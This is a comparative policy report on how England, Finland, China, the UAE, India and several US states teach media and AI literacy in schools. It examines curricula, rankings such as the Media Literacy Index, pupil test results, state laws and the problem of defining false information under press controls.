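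Pupils' chances of discussing the news at school are already unequal. The Current Affairs Education Commission surveyed 6,901 pupils in Years 5 to 12 and 565 teachers at 60 schools in England for its report *Real Talk*, published in December 2026. Tes reports that pupils in the north of England were less likely to discuss news and current affairs in lessons. Flora Letanka, a member of the commission, writes in *Schools need support to tackle the algorithmic curriculum* (Schools Week, 2026) that few Year 8 pupils, aged 12 or 13, would say they had heard about the latest big story from a newspaper or a mainstream news channel. According to the October letter, children from poorer households are also less likely to have discussed at school how to judge whether online news is true, or how to use AI responsibly.

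The regional finding deserves some caution because pupils at the same school share teachers and a timetable, so their answers resemble each other. As a result, 115 pupils from one school provide much less information than 115 from different schools. If a tenth of the variation in answers lies between schools, the survey's 6,901 pupils provide about as much information as 560 pupils chosen independently. That is enough to detect a large gap between regions, but a small one could be due to which schools took part. Letanka also runs the Economist Educational Foundation, which promotes news discussion in schools and signed the October letter. Pupils who often discuss the news may still be poor at judging which of it is true.

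Even so, the figures are a reason to put media literacy into a binding curriculum. A pupil's access to these lessons now depends largely on her school and her teachers' interests. Requiring every school to teach them could narrow the gap in access, if the schools now doing least get the most help.

### Whether the government will measure the effect

The Department is consulting on the content of the curriculum, its implementation, the first group of GCSEs and Progress 8, and promises to publish a summary of the responses. It has also published an assessment of how the changes might affect different groups of people. Its consultation page does not announce a study of whether pupils become better at judging what they read and watch. The summary will show what teachers and campaigners think of the plans, and the equality assessment cannot measure what pupils learn in 2029 because it was made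 in 2026.

Other results will not show whether the new lessons work. GCSE computing grades will cover only pupils who choose the subject, and PISA 2029 will come too early to measure the lessons' effect. If every school starts in September 2028, there will also be no untaught group in England for comparison.

The government has paid for this kind of research before. For a media-literacy programme run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, researchers at LSE evaluated digital citizenship lessons in UK schools to measure changes in pupils' media literacy and attitudes to misinformation. They worked with Common Sense Media, the American non-profit that wrote the lessons. This is convenient for access to schools, but Common Sense Media has a stake in the result.

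The wait until 2028 leaves time for a trial in which a lottery decides which volunteer schools start first, once the final texts are out in summer 2027. If a tenth of the variation in scores again lies between schools, testing 50 pupils in each of 100 schools would give a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.

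## Finland: media literacy in every school subject

In Finland, teachers of every subject share the teaching of media literacy, which has no subject of its own. England plans to teach much of it in citizenship and spread the rest across other subjects. Other countries often treat Finland as a model. Monocle's *What other countries can learn from Finland’s world-beating media literacy* (2025), for example, starts from the country's long run at the top of the Media Literacy Index, an international ranking. But the index isn't based on tests of pupils' media literacy, and Finnish pupils' results on such tests are more mixed.

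### Multiliteracy in the core curriculum

The Finnish government sets the law, the general aims of schooling and the distribution of lesson hours, according to the European Training Foundation's *Curriculum Development and Teachers’ Autonomy in the Finnish Education System* (2024). The Finnish National Agency for Education then writes a national core curriculum, and local authorities base their own curricula on it. The agency adopted the current core curriculum for basic education (ages 7 to 16) in 2014, and schools began teaching it in 2016.

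Seven "transversal" competences run through every subject in this curriculum. One is multiliteracy, which the Finnish National Agency for Education's *Description of seven different transversal competence areas* defines as the ability to interpret, produce and judge many kinds of text. "Text" here includes pictures, sounds, numbers and films as well as writing. A maths teacher who asks why a chart's axis starts at 90 instead of 0 is therefore teaching multiliteracy, as is an art teacher who compares election posters.

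Multiliteracy is broader than media literacy, and other competences cover parts of media literacy, including examining advertising critically, dealing with conflicting information and assessing the effects of media. The description of the seven competences does not mention misinformation, algorithms or AI. Its wording is general enough to cover deepfakes, which did not exist in 2014, but it does not require teachers to discuss them.

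Multiliteracy is also part of the curricula for early childhood education and upper secondary school. Desmarais (2025), in *Finland’s war on fake news starts in schools*, describes how the work changes with age. Three-year-olds look for pictures or sounds they find funny. At seven or eight, a teacher helps children decide whether something they found online is reliable. At nine or ten, they compile their own research and consider which perspectives they may have left out. This gives them practice in recognising source bias, starting with their own.

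Nina Penttinen, a counsellor at the national agency, told Desmarais that teachers decide how to fit critical thinking into their lessons and whether pupils meet expectations. A history teacher can therefore use this week's news without waiting for a new syllabus. The drawback is that it is hard to see when a teacher neglects critical thinking. Pupils in Helsinki get no separate mark for transversal competences, according to the city's short guide to its curriculum, *Helsingin kaupungin perusopetuksen opetussuunnitelman lyhyt esittely* (2021). The school report of a pupil who has had almost no practice at judging sources may therefore look the same as anyone else's.

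Finland's 2019 national media education policy covers the whole population, including older people. According to Finland Toolbox (2023), which provides presentation material about the country, the policy aims to make media education comprehensive, high-quality and consistent across Finland. The aim of consistency suggests that some schools were doing more than others. In 2021 a government programme published descriptions of good and advanced media-literacy skills for each year of basic education. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *New Literacies Programme* describes them as support material, so schools do not have to use them.

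### What Finland has added on AI

Finland's core curriculum still dates from 2014, although Euronews' *After decades of teaching media literacy, Finland equips students with skills* reported in January 2026 that the country had added AI literacy to it. Teachers have begun to teach AI literacy, but the main national change is a set of recommendations on AI, which the education ministry and the national education agency published in March 2025 for every level from early childhood to adult education.

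According to Eurydice's *National reforms in general school education* (2026), a European Commission summary of Finnish policy, the recommendations say that the municipalities and other bodies that run schools must have a clear policy on AI, guide their staff and check that each tool complies with the law on data protection, copyright and AI. These duties concern how schools use AI more than what pupils learn about it. Slides by the Finnish National Agency for Education (2025) show that the background material includes some teaching content, with sections on AI literacy and on bias in AI. Desmarais adds that the guidelines encourage teachers to tell pupils about the errors and biases that AI tools can produce. This brings algorithmic bias into the classroom more directly than the 2014 description of competences does.

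Penttinen acknowledged that, because the guidelines are not part of the curriculum, schools and teachers may not adopt them. In its notice about the recommendations, *Tekoäly varhaiskasvatuksessa ja koulutuksessa*, the agency Opetushallitus says that it promotes AI literacy as part of its support for the existing curricula.

Other organisations have produced much of the more detailed material. In August 2026 the fact-checking organisation Faktabaari published *Tekoälystä tukiälyksi*, which draws on the framework from the OECD and the European Union to describe the AI skills learners should have at each stage from early childhood to university. Researchers and their partners in the Generation AI project offer free classroom tools, which people in over 50 countries have used more than 200,000 times, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Europe's best AI literacy initiative for education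 comes from Finland*. The telecoms companies Elisa and Nokia are backing a scheme for up to 19,000 pupils aged about 12 in its first year, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa and Nokia support scheme to teach Finnish pupils AI literacy*. This is well under half of a year group.

Pupils' accounts suggest that the teaching is patchy. In September 2026 two children's organisations, Itla and Digirauha, funded a national survey of 11- to 17-year-olds. Xinhua's *Widespread AI use among Finnish youth raises safety, literacy concerns* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of respondents used AI and that more than half had learned about it by experimenting. Many said that their school had given them little guidance on AI's benefits, risks and rules. About a third said they found it difficult to recognise AI-generated images and videos, which measures their confidence rather than their skill.

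A new core curriculum could make some of this a requirement. It is planned to be issued by 31 October 2027, according to a document from Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta. A committee of MPs explains in *Valiokunnan mietintö SiVM 7/2026 vp* (2026) that, under the same reform, the national agency will set a minimum standard for each subject in each year. Demokraatti's *Kympille kansalliset kriteerit, vasta vitonen pelastaa tuplaamiselta* (2026) reports that pupils will have to reach the standard for a mark of 5 in every subject to move up a year.

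Multiliteracy is not a subject, so this guarantee will protect it only where the agency writes it into the standards for Finnish, history or another subject. The people writing those standards have little time. In November, Niemelä (2026) reported in *Jättimäistä opetussuunnitelmaa tehdään kiireellä* that the draft was due within a couple of months and that the textbooks would have to be rewritten in a year and a half.

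### A lesson for ten-year-olds and a unit for teenagers

Euronews describes a lesson that Ville Vanhanen taught to fourth-graders at Tapanila Primary School in Helsinki. The children had to judge whether an item was fact or fiction, which ten-year-old Ilo Lindgren found "a little bit hard". The class had practised on headlines and short texts in earlier years. In another recent lesson, the children had to list five things to check when deciding whether online news is trustworthy. They are now learning to recognise AI-generated pictures and videos.

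The value of such a list depends on what the children put on it. Looking for spelling mistakes won't catch a hoax that a chatbot has written in perfect Finnish, but finding out who published the story might. Penttinen suggests a strong emotional reaction as one warning sign of a fake picture, although a genuine photograph of a bombed street will produce one too. Leo Pekkala, deputy director of the National Audiovisual Institute, told Desmarais that deepfakes are very hard to tell from real material. The hope is that pupils will notice when something seems off and then check another source, a step that matters more as fakes improve.

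The city of Turku has a unit for teenagers called *Tekoälyn perusteet ja käyttö opiskelussa* (2026), or "The basics of AI and its use in studying". TOP-keskus made it for pupils in grades 8 and 9, who are about 14 to 16, and for students in upper secondary and vocational education. It opens with a three-minute video titled "AI as a friend?" and also covers recommender algorithms. The video's question suits this audience, because one in five respondents to the September survey had discussed something with AI that they did not want to share with other people.

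The Turku unit teaches AI literacy more than media literacy. A pupil could learn from it why an app keeps showing her videos about a miracle diet, but she would still need a health or biology lesson to find out whether the diet works. In Finland, teachers of those subjects are meant to provide that lesson. In 2024, according to Euronews, every 15-year-old starting upper secondary school also received an "ABC Book of Media Literacy", which the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat helped produce.

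### What the Media Literacy Index measures

Finland came first in every edition of the Media Literacy Index from 2017 to 2023. *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (Open Society Institute – Sofia, 2026) ranks it second of 41 European countries, a fraction of a point behind Denmark. The institute, a Bulgarian think tank, builds the index from other organisations' statistics. Education, mostly measured by PISA results, counts for 45 per cent of the score and press freedom for 40 per cent. Trust in other people counts for 10 per cent, and a United Nations measure of how people can take part in politics online counts for 5 per cent.

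None of these tests whether people can recognise a false story. The institute acknowledges this, describing its index as measuring "if not media literacy itself, then predictors of media literacy". If Finland abolished its media-literacy lessons, its score would stay the same unless reading, trust or another component of the index also changed.

The United Kingdom is tenth with 62 points to Finland's 71. The following comparison shows where Finland's lead comes from, with each country's score on each indicator multiplied by that indicator's weight.

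| Ingredient | Weight | Finland | UK | Contribution to Finland's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom (two indices) | 40% | 73, 73 | 56, 61 | +5.8 |
| PISA reading, maths, science | 40% | 64, 61, 69 | 66, 64, 64 | −0.5 |
| Enrolment in higher education | 5% | 73 | 52 | +1.1 |
| Trust in other people | 10% | 89 | 59 | +3.0 |
| Online political participation | 5% | 65 | 76 | −0.6 |

Press freedom and trust account for the whole 8.8-point gap, and the other components cancel each other out. The PISA scores, the only component based on what school pupils can do, are slightly higher for the UK.

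The institute still calls Finland the "best-case scenario" and links its results to many years of media-literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards. That may be right, but the index can't show it, because it has no data on how much media literacy any country teaches. Others treat the index as a measure of media literacy itself, rather than of its predictors. CMPF's *Finland 2026* (2026), a study of media pluralism, for example, cites the 2023 edition as showing that Finland ranks first "in terms of media literacy".

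### How well Finnish pupils do in tests

Carita Kiili and colleagues tested the skill more directly in *Exploring early adolescents' evaluation of academic and commercial online resources related to health* (2018). They asked 426 Finnish pupils aged 12 and 13 to evaluate an academic and a commercial web page about a health question. The pupils' ability to do this was limited, especially with the commercial page, where they needed to notice that the publisher had something to sell. The study came too early to judge the 2014 curriculum, which had only just reached classrooms, but it shows that decades of earlier media education had not made this skill routine among Finnish pupils of that age.

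ICILS, the IEA's international computer-literacy study, tests pupils in their eighth year of school on computer tasks, some of which involve finding and judging information. In 2023 Finland averaged 507 points, above the international average of 476 but below South Korea (540) and the Czech Republic (525). Both of those countries score more than ten points lower than Finland on the Media Literacy Index.

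Finland's ICILS average had also fallen, from 531 in 2018. Schools introduced the curriculum year group by year group, and it reached the eighth grade in August 2018, so the pupils tested earlier that year had not followed it. Those tested in 2023 had followed it since second grade. The results therefore show no improvement to credit to the curriculum, but they don't mean that multiliteracy made pupils worse. The pandemic came between the two rounds, scores fell in Denmark and Germany too, and ICILS also tests skills such as laying out a presentation.

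Reading scores have also fallen. Finnish 15-year-olds averaged 520 in PISA 2018 and 490 in PISA 2022, the round that the index uses. In 2022, the UK averaged 494 and the United States 504.

### Other explanations for Finland's resilience

Pekkala told Desmarais that disinformation campaigns have had limited success in Finland, and that international conspiracy theories about COVID-19 never spread very widely there. He knows the country well, but this is his impression rather than a measurement, and his institute promotes media education. Most of the people he is describing were adults who had left school before schools taught multiliteracy, so if education protected them, it was an older kind of schooling.

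Good reading is one possible explanation. Finland came top in reading in the first PISA round, in 2000, and those 15-year-olds are now about 40. Strong readers find it easier to follow a long correction or notice that an article doesn't support its headline. If this is the main explanation, the recent fall in reading scores is a bigger concern for Finland than any gap in its AI guidelines. But in the study by Kiili and colleagues, reading skill was only weakly related to how well pupils evaluated the two pages, so reading probably isn't the whole explanation.

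Trust is another factor. CMPF notes that Finland ranked first for trust in the media in 2024 and fifth for press freedom in 2025. People who trust a reliable newspaper have less reason to get news from an anonymous channel, and they can be well informed without being skilled at checking information. A convincing imitation of that newspaper may also fool them easily. Schools could have helped build this trust, but so could honest government and good journalism, and a ranking of countries cannot show how much each contributed.

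The Finnish language probably helped as well. Only about five million people speak it as their first language, so a hoax written in Finnish has a small audience, and clumsy translation used to expose many foreign hoaxes. AI systems now write fluent Finnish at almost no cost, so this protection is shrinking regardless of what schools do.

Teacher training would help explain how the lessons work rather than replace them as an explanation. Finnish schoolteachers generally have a master's degree, and the curriculum relies on them to decide what multiliteracy means in physics or music. A country that copied the curriculum but not the training would give the same freedom to less prepared teachers. England's plan for a named subject with listed content depends less on each teacher's judgement, although it still needs good teaching.

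## China, the United Arab Emirates and India: compulsory lessons on AI

China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India have built their new programmes around AI as a technology, whereas Finland and England added AI to existing teaching about texts, citizenship and computing. The three governments mainly want pupils who can use AI and eventually build it, so their announced plans include little about judging information. "Compulsory" means something different in each country. The UAE made AI an official subject in every public school. China's ministry sets the direction, while local authorities fix the number of lessons. India's new curriculum applies directly only to schools under one national examination board.

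### China's stages and its limits on generative AI

China aims to make AI teaching "basically universal" in schools by 2030, under its Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). On 12 May 2025 one of the ministry's committees released two guides, one on what pupils should learn about AI at each stage and the other on how pupils, teachers and school managers may use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators.

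In the table below, the middle column relies on Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025) and on a report by AI-SLI (2026), a Beijing Normal University group that used AI to help draft it. The last column comes from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025).

| Stage | What pupils learn about AI | Pupils' use of generative AI |
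|---|---|---|
| Primary (grades 1–6) | Basic technologies such as voice recognition and image classification | No independent use of open-ended generation |
| Junior high (grades 7–9) | How machine learning works; building a simple AI agent; identifying misinformation in AI outputs | Some analysis of the logic of generated content |
| Senior high (grades 10–12) | The technical features and social impact of generative AI; building models | Exploratory work linked to how the technology works |

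The primary-school ban still allows teachers to use these tools in class. Huang and Li (2025), in *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育*, describe a Beijing primary school where pupils reading a text about a kitten entered sentences about its mischief into an AI program. The program turned the sentences into a picture.

The ministry also gives pupils a list of things to avoid, including copying AI text into homework, using AI in exams and typing in personal information. According to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025), the guide forbids teachers to substitute generative AI for their core teaching or use it to answer pupils' questions directly. But the Chinese Ministry of Education's later *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which five departments issued in April, promotes AI for marking, tutoring and answering questions.

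Neither guide is a law or regulation. China Media Project's *AI Joins China's Primary Schools* (2025) treats the general guide as more of a statement of intent and finds it unclear how strictly schools will have to follow it. The 2026 plan is firmer, in that schools are to offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality". Local authorities are to get help writing their own curriculum guidelines, and the plan sets no national number of hours.

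### Class hours in Beijing and Guangzhou

Beijing's work plan of March 2025 requires at least eight class hours of AI a year. Huang and Li report that the lessons began that autumn in more than 1,400 schools. The city supplied a first batch of 160 sets of materials, each with about 15 minutes of video, a teaching guide and an activity sheet. A Chinese class hour usually lasts 40 or 45 minutes, so the eight required class hours amount to six hours a year or less.

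Guangzhou requires more class hours. Its Education Bureau's *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施* sets a minimum of three a term in grades 1 and 2, and one every two weeks, or roughly 20 a year, in grades 3 to 8. Schools can schedule these hours within information technology, science, labour education and other subjects, so some of the 20 may be lessons they would have given anyway under another name.

These totals leave little time to teach pupils how to judge information. If a junior high teacher in Beijing spent a quarter of the minimum on misinformation, her pupils would get two lessons on it a year. In its description of that stage, the city instead emphasizes training models and using generative AI in study and daily life.

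### What Chinese pupils learn about false information and bias

The general guide's content on misinformation concerns AI outputs. Pupils learn to check whether a chatbot has invented a battle or misquoted a poem. The wording does not cover a false rumour that a neighbour typed into a group chat, although a teacher could easily include it. *AI in education*, by the research consultancy China Policy, adds that the guidelines aim to develop pupils' ability to detect AI-generated content. Chinese rules have required labels on such content since September 2025, so pupils can start by looking for a label, although anyone can crop it out.

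In its generative AI guide, the ministry tells pupils not to use AI "rashly" for information before they have consulted good textbooks or authoritative sources. This is sensible for simple factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, but it doesn't help pupils work out which sources should count as authoritative, which is most of what media-literacy teachers try to teach.

The same guide mentions algorithmic bias only in its advice on managing schools. It says schools should avoid bias that misjudges disadvantaged groups when they use AI to analyse pupils' behaviour and warn of psychological crises. They should also make sure that skewed training data does not push out the views of minorities when they use AI to generate teaching materials for remote areas. Older pupils could discuss these serious examples, but the guide's list of pupils' responsibilities leaves out bias. A senior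 high teacher could still cover it under the social impact of generative AI.

One of the Beijing lessons came close to covering algorithmic bias. Fifth-graders at the primary section of Ritan Middle School made faces at a camera and watched an AI system label them "happy", "surprised" or "angry". Their teacher also discussed how to use AI safely. The class could have studied bias by checking whether the system made more mistakes with children who wear glasses. They could also have asked whether a smile shows that someone is happy.

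Schools may have more reason to teach the technical side. According to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, the guidelines aim to include AI literacy in pupils' "comprehensive quality evaluations", the records of activities and conduct that schools keep alongside exam results. A working program or a competition prize is easier to enter in such a record than a pupil's decision to check a rumour before forwarding it.

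### The UAE's new subject

The UAE introduced AI as an official subject in public schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, in the 2025–26 school year. *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists seven content areas. Five are about understanding AI and making things with it: basic ideas, data and algorithms, using software, practical applications, and designing projects. The other two are ethical awareness, and policy and community involvement.

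Kindergarten children learn about AI through stories and play. In Cycle 1, the first years of primary school, pupils compare machines with people. In Cycle 2, roughly ages 10 to 13, they design and evaluate AI systems and learn about "bias and algorithms" and ethical use. In Cycle 3, they prepare for university and work through simulated real-world scenarios and "command engineering", which probably means writing effective instructions for an AI system.

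Algorithmic bias therefore has a clearer place in the UAE's announcement than in China's generative AI guide. Pupils who have built a small system are also well placed to find out where it goes wrong. False information and deepfakes do not appear in WAM's account, though teachers could cover both under ethical awareness. Judging by the list, pupils will spend far more time making and using AI than checking what other people have made with it.

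Ben Jaafar (2026), in *The UAE wants to teach schoolchildren how to question AI*, describes the idea of bringing AI education to every school as visionary. The ministry's choice of partners may make it harder to teach pupils to question AI. The partners include two companies that sell AI, Presight and AI71, along with a university and a teacher-training college. The companies know the technology well, but they have an interest in pupils seeing it as useful and safe.

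The ministry added no teaching hours in the first year. Teachers fitted AI into an existing subject called Computing, Creative Design and Innovation, so AI lessons must have displaced some of its content. In August 2026 the ministry merged AI and that subject into one, "Artificial Intelligence and Technology", for Cycles 1 to 3. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27*, reports that the ministry also changed the priority of topics and aligned the new AI lessons with a national framework.

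A week later the government announced the AI curriculum for all schools, as Paul (2026) reported in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*. This includes private schools, which teach the great majority of pupils in Dubai, and many of which follow British, Indian or American curricula. The state can already reach these schools through its decree law on the national curriculum, which covers compulsory subjects in private schools that follow other curricula. According to UAE Legislation, the government's legal website, this reinforces "shared identity and values".

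### India's curriculum for Classes 3 to 8

India's plan combines AI with computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps, finding patterns and writing instructions that a person or machine can follow. In October 2025 the education ministry said teaching would start from Class 3, at about age eight, in the 2026–27 school year. Pandit (2025) reported in *Students to learn AI, computational thinking from Class 3 starting 2026–27* that training, curriculum materials and digital content would be ready by December 2025.

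India's education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched the curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 on 1 April 2026, according to *Union Education Minister launches CBSE's new curriculum* (2026), a release from the government's press office, PIB. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), which sets courses and exams for its member schools, developed the curriculum with NCERT, the council that writes national textbooks.

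The launch came before the teachers were ready. News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026) reported that Sanjay Kumar, the ministry's top schools official, said in May that teachers would train during the summer break and lessons would begin when schools reopened. If schools kept to that timetable, the first pupils have had about five months of lessons by December 2026.

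Only a minority of India's schools currently teach AI from Class 3. CBSE has about 30,000 of the country's roughly 1.5 million schools. Its schools are larger than average, so its share of pupils is higher, but most Indian children attend schools that follow a state board. States often adopt or adapt NCERT's textbooks, so the lessons may spread to those schools.

AI teaching for older pupils in India is changing. CBSE (2026) stopped offering its AI courses to new Class 9 pupils in 2026–27, while Class 10 pupils continue under the old scheme. NCERT is to supply modules for Classes 9 to 12, which schools will assess internally. In May it was still writing AI textbooks for those classes. The old Class 9 elective had units on AI ethics, including bias, and on generative AI. Many more pupils could study these topics if the new modules keep them, but if the modules drop them, even the few who would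 have taken the elective could miss out.

According to NDTV's *CBSE Introduces AI Curriculum From Class 3*, the curriculum for younger classes aims to produce "AI-ready learners" with problem-solving skills and digital literacy. Classes 6 to 8 work on cross-subject projects. Digital literacy could include bias, AI-generated content and false information, but none is a stated aim. India's best evidence on teaching about misinformation comes from a separate randomised trial in the state of Bihar.

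### What "false information" means where the state controls the press

Teaching pupils to reject false information gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what is false. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, the UAE 164th and India 151st. In *Chilling Legislation* (2023), Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw studied laws against false information in 78 countries and found that many define the term vaguely, which leaves officials to decide what it covers.

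Much false information is false by anyone's standard. In January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread on Chinese social media after an earthquake in Tibet. A lesson that helps a 13-year-old recognise such a picture, or a fake cancer cure, is useful under any government.

Checking a message against official announcements can fail when officials are wrong or have something to hide. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading untrue statements after he warned colleagues about patients with SARS. The illness was actually COVID-19, which a closely related virus causes, but he was right that it was dangerous. A pupil who compared his message with official announcements that week would have marked it as misinformation. The police withdrew the reprimand after a government inquiry.

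Under China's guide, the use of AI in schools must be "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation", which suggests that the ministry wants more from AI than accuracy. The media researcher David Bandurski has traced a similar party phrase, "correct guidance of public opinion", to the tightening of news controls after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The five departments' 2026 plan calls for AI models for "ideological and political education" and for security reviews to keep generated content "positive" and "healthy". Such a review might reject an accurate report of a local official's corruption and approve a flattering story with a false statistic.

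These controls also limit which errors pupils can find in AI outputs. A pupil may notice that a chatbot has given the wrong length for the Yangtze, but she is much less likely to notice what it leaves out. Chinese chatbots generally refuse to discuss the events of 1989, for example. This kind of omission is source bias, and to detect it she needs a source that includes what the chatbot omits.

Lateral reading has the same problem, because it depends on sources that are free to disagree. Suppose a pupil checks a claim about a factory explosion and finds the same account on five news sites. Their agreement is strong evidence if the five newsrooms investigated separately, but if they all had to reprint the state agency's report, she has found only one source. Even if she followed every step correctly, she may have no way to tell which happened.

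The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime punishes people who spread false news online, and it also covers reports that contradict official announcements. A teacher who asked pupils to test a ministry's statement against foreign reporting would therefore be taking a risk, though she could safely show them how to expose a fake advertisement.

India's press is freer, and the limits on the government's power over online speech are still in dispute. In 2023 the government made a rule that let an official unit label online claims about the government's work as fake, false or misleading. The Bombay High Court struck down the rule in September 2024. Indian pupils can consult independent fact-checkers such as Alt News, although police arrested one of its founders in 2022 over an old tweet.

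### Evidence on what pupils have learned

None of the three governments has published results showing that its lessons make pupils better at judging information. The UAE has come closest to evaluating its lessons. At the end of the first year, its education ministry sent questionnaires to pupils in Cycles 2 and 3 and to parents, according to Al Bayan's *«التربية» تقيّم أثر منهج الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد عامه الأول* (2026). Pupils answered questions about how well they understood AI and whether the subject had helped them think creatively, solve problems and make decisions. Parents reported on their children's technical skills and responsible use of AI.

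Questionnaires like these can show that a unit bored 11-year-olds or that families want more help, but they measure opinions about learning rather than learning itself. All public schools started the course in the same year, so the ministry has no comparison group of public-school pupils who went without it. Two months later the ministry merged the subject with computing, so the answers describe a version of the course that no longer exists.

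China's 2026 plan calls for large-scale assessments of teachers' AI skills, but its paragraph on AI courses for pupils does not call for similar assessments. India's lessons are too new to have produced a full year of results, and internal marks in Classes 9 to 12 will be hard to compare between schools.

A proper trial in any of the three countries would face a further problem if officials decided which test items count as true. Suppose a test has 20 items, and officials have mislabelled 4 of them for political reasons. A pupil who always agrees with the authorities scores 20, while one who judges every item correctly scores 16. Lessons that taught pupils to defer to the authorities would then appear to have made them better at telling true from false. Researchers could avoid this by using only items that anyone can check, such as recycled photographs and invented cures, but the results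 would not show how pupils judge political news.

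## The United States: state laws without a national curriculum

Federal law bars the American government from setting a school curriculum, so it could not make AI a compulsory subject as the UAE did. The Constitution doesn't mention education, so the states are responsible for it. When Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, it denied the department control over what schools teach and which textbooks they use. In 2015 it also barred federal officials from requiring states to adopt particular standards in order to receive grants. The federal government can still fund projects it favours, such as training teachers to use AI.

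Each state writes standards, which list what pupils should know or be able to do by a certain grade, and local school districts choose the lessons and materials. A legislature that wants schools to teach media literacy can therefore require districts to teach it, as New Jersey's did, or ask state officials to change their guidance. California's legislature asked officials to consider such a change.

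| | California AB 873 (2023) | California AB 2876 (2024) | New Jersey's law (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Media literacy | AI literacy | Information literacy, including media literacy |
| Who must act | State curriculum commission | State curriculum commission | State board of education and every school district |
| Duty | "shall consider incorporating" | "shall consider incorporating" | "shall incorporate instruction" |
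| Subjects | English, maths, science, history-social science | Maths, science, history-social science | Wherever the district finds appropriate |
| Ages | About 5 to 18 | About 5 to 18 | About 5 to 18 |
| Money in the law | None | None | None |
| Start | Next revision of each subject's framework | Next revision of each subject's framework | Expected in September 2027 |

### California's duty to consider

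The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 873* (2023) requires the Instructional Quality Commission to consider adding media literacy when it next revises the state's curriculum frameworks. The frameworks are guides to teaching each subject, and districts can depart from them. The commission could discuss media literacy at one meeting, decide against adding it and still comply. The bill doesn't require any teacher to teach anything, though people often describe it as a requirement to teach media literacy in every grade.

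The legislature's reasons for acting were much stronger than the duty it created. It found that California had no official framework to ensure that every pupil learned media literacy, and that online misinformation had interfered with democratic decisions and threatened public health. It also cited a Stanford study in which 82 per cent of middle school pupils, aged about 11 to 14, struggled to tell advertisements from news stories. *AB 873* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Education's analysis for a hearing six months before the governor signed the bill, already describes a duty to consider, so the weak wording was not a last-minute concession.

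According to the state's lawyers, the bill created no new duty for bodies such as school districts, which California calls a "local program", so an inspector would have nothing to check in a school. For training, teachers have a list of media-literacy resources and courses that an earlier law requires the state education department to keep online.

AB 2876 added AI literacy to the same section of the education code. It defines AI literacy as knowing how AI works and how to use it, "including its limitations, implications, and ethical considerations". That could cover algorithmic bias, although the law doesn't mention it. The commission doesn't have to consider AI literacy for the subject of English, so pupils might study a chatbot's errors in science but not in English lessons, where they learn to judge an argument.

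The second law also requires the commission to consider both media literacy and AI literacy when it sets the criteria for textbooks and other materials that the state adopts. This may matter more than the frameworks, because publishers want to sell to a state with more than five million pupils.

Summaries of these laws can easily omit the word "consider". *California Assembly Bill 2876* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the statute but opens with a summary that says the commission must incorporate AI literacy, rather than consider doing so.

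Both laws are in force, but neither sets a date for the next revision of any framework. The state board adopted its current maths framework in July 2023, three months before the governor signed AB 873. It had kept the previous one for about ten years, so maths teachers may not get a new one until the 2030s.

### New Jersey's duty to teach

The New Jersey Legislature's *Directs DOE to develop New Jersey Student Learning Standards in information literacy* (2023) requires every district in the state to teach information literacy from kindergarten to grade 12. Information literacy means recognising when one needs information, then finding, judging and using it. According to School Library Journal's *New Jersey Becomes First State to Mandate K–12 Information Literacy Curricular Standards*, the state's library association drafted the original bill in 2016. Librarians also held a majority on the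 committee that wrote the standards.

The law lists seven topics that the standards must include, such as the difference between primary and secondary sources and the difference between facts, points of view and opinions. Misinformation isn't on the list, although it was a large part of the case for the law. The president of the teachers' union, NJEA, welcomed the law because he thought misinformation and disinformation were eroding the foundations of democracy. The neutral wording may have helped the bill attract sponsors from both parties, eight Democrats and five Republicans.

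The draft New Jersey Department of Education's *New Jersey Student Learning Standards* set out what pupils should be able to do at four points:

- By the end of grade 2 (age 7 or 8), they compare two sources that a teacher has chosen.
- By the end of grade 5, they explain the social and legal consequences of using unverified information.
- By the end of grade 8, they analyse how reliable an author is and what the author wants to achieve.
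- By the end of grade 12, they verify "human-created and AI-generated outputs".

In this part of the draft, "bias" means source bias or a pupil's own preconceptions. Algorithmic bias doesn't appear, and AI features mostly as a research assistant. Older pupils may use it to evaluate sources. If a chatbot wrongly tells a pupil that a health website is reliable, then to catch the error she has to look up the site's owner elsewhere, which she could have done without the chatbot.

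The department has also proposed new standards for preschool. NJ Spotlight News (2026) describes one suggested activity in which children ask a digital tool about the weather and then confirm the answer with their own observations.

The New Jersey State Library ran online training workshops in the summer and autumn of 2025, before the draft standards came out, using a grant from the federal Institute of Museum and Library Services. In March 2025, President Trump had ordered officials to cut that agency to the legal minimum, though a federal court later blocked the cuts. A state that relies on federal grants to train teachers can therefore lose the training even if its own law stays the same.

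New Jersey reviews its districts every few years and checks whether each district's written curriculum follows the state standards. Reviewers can spot a missing document this way, but they can't tell whether pupils have become better at judging sources. The law doesn't require a test of information literacy.

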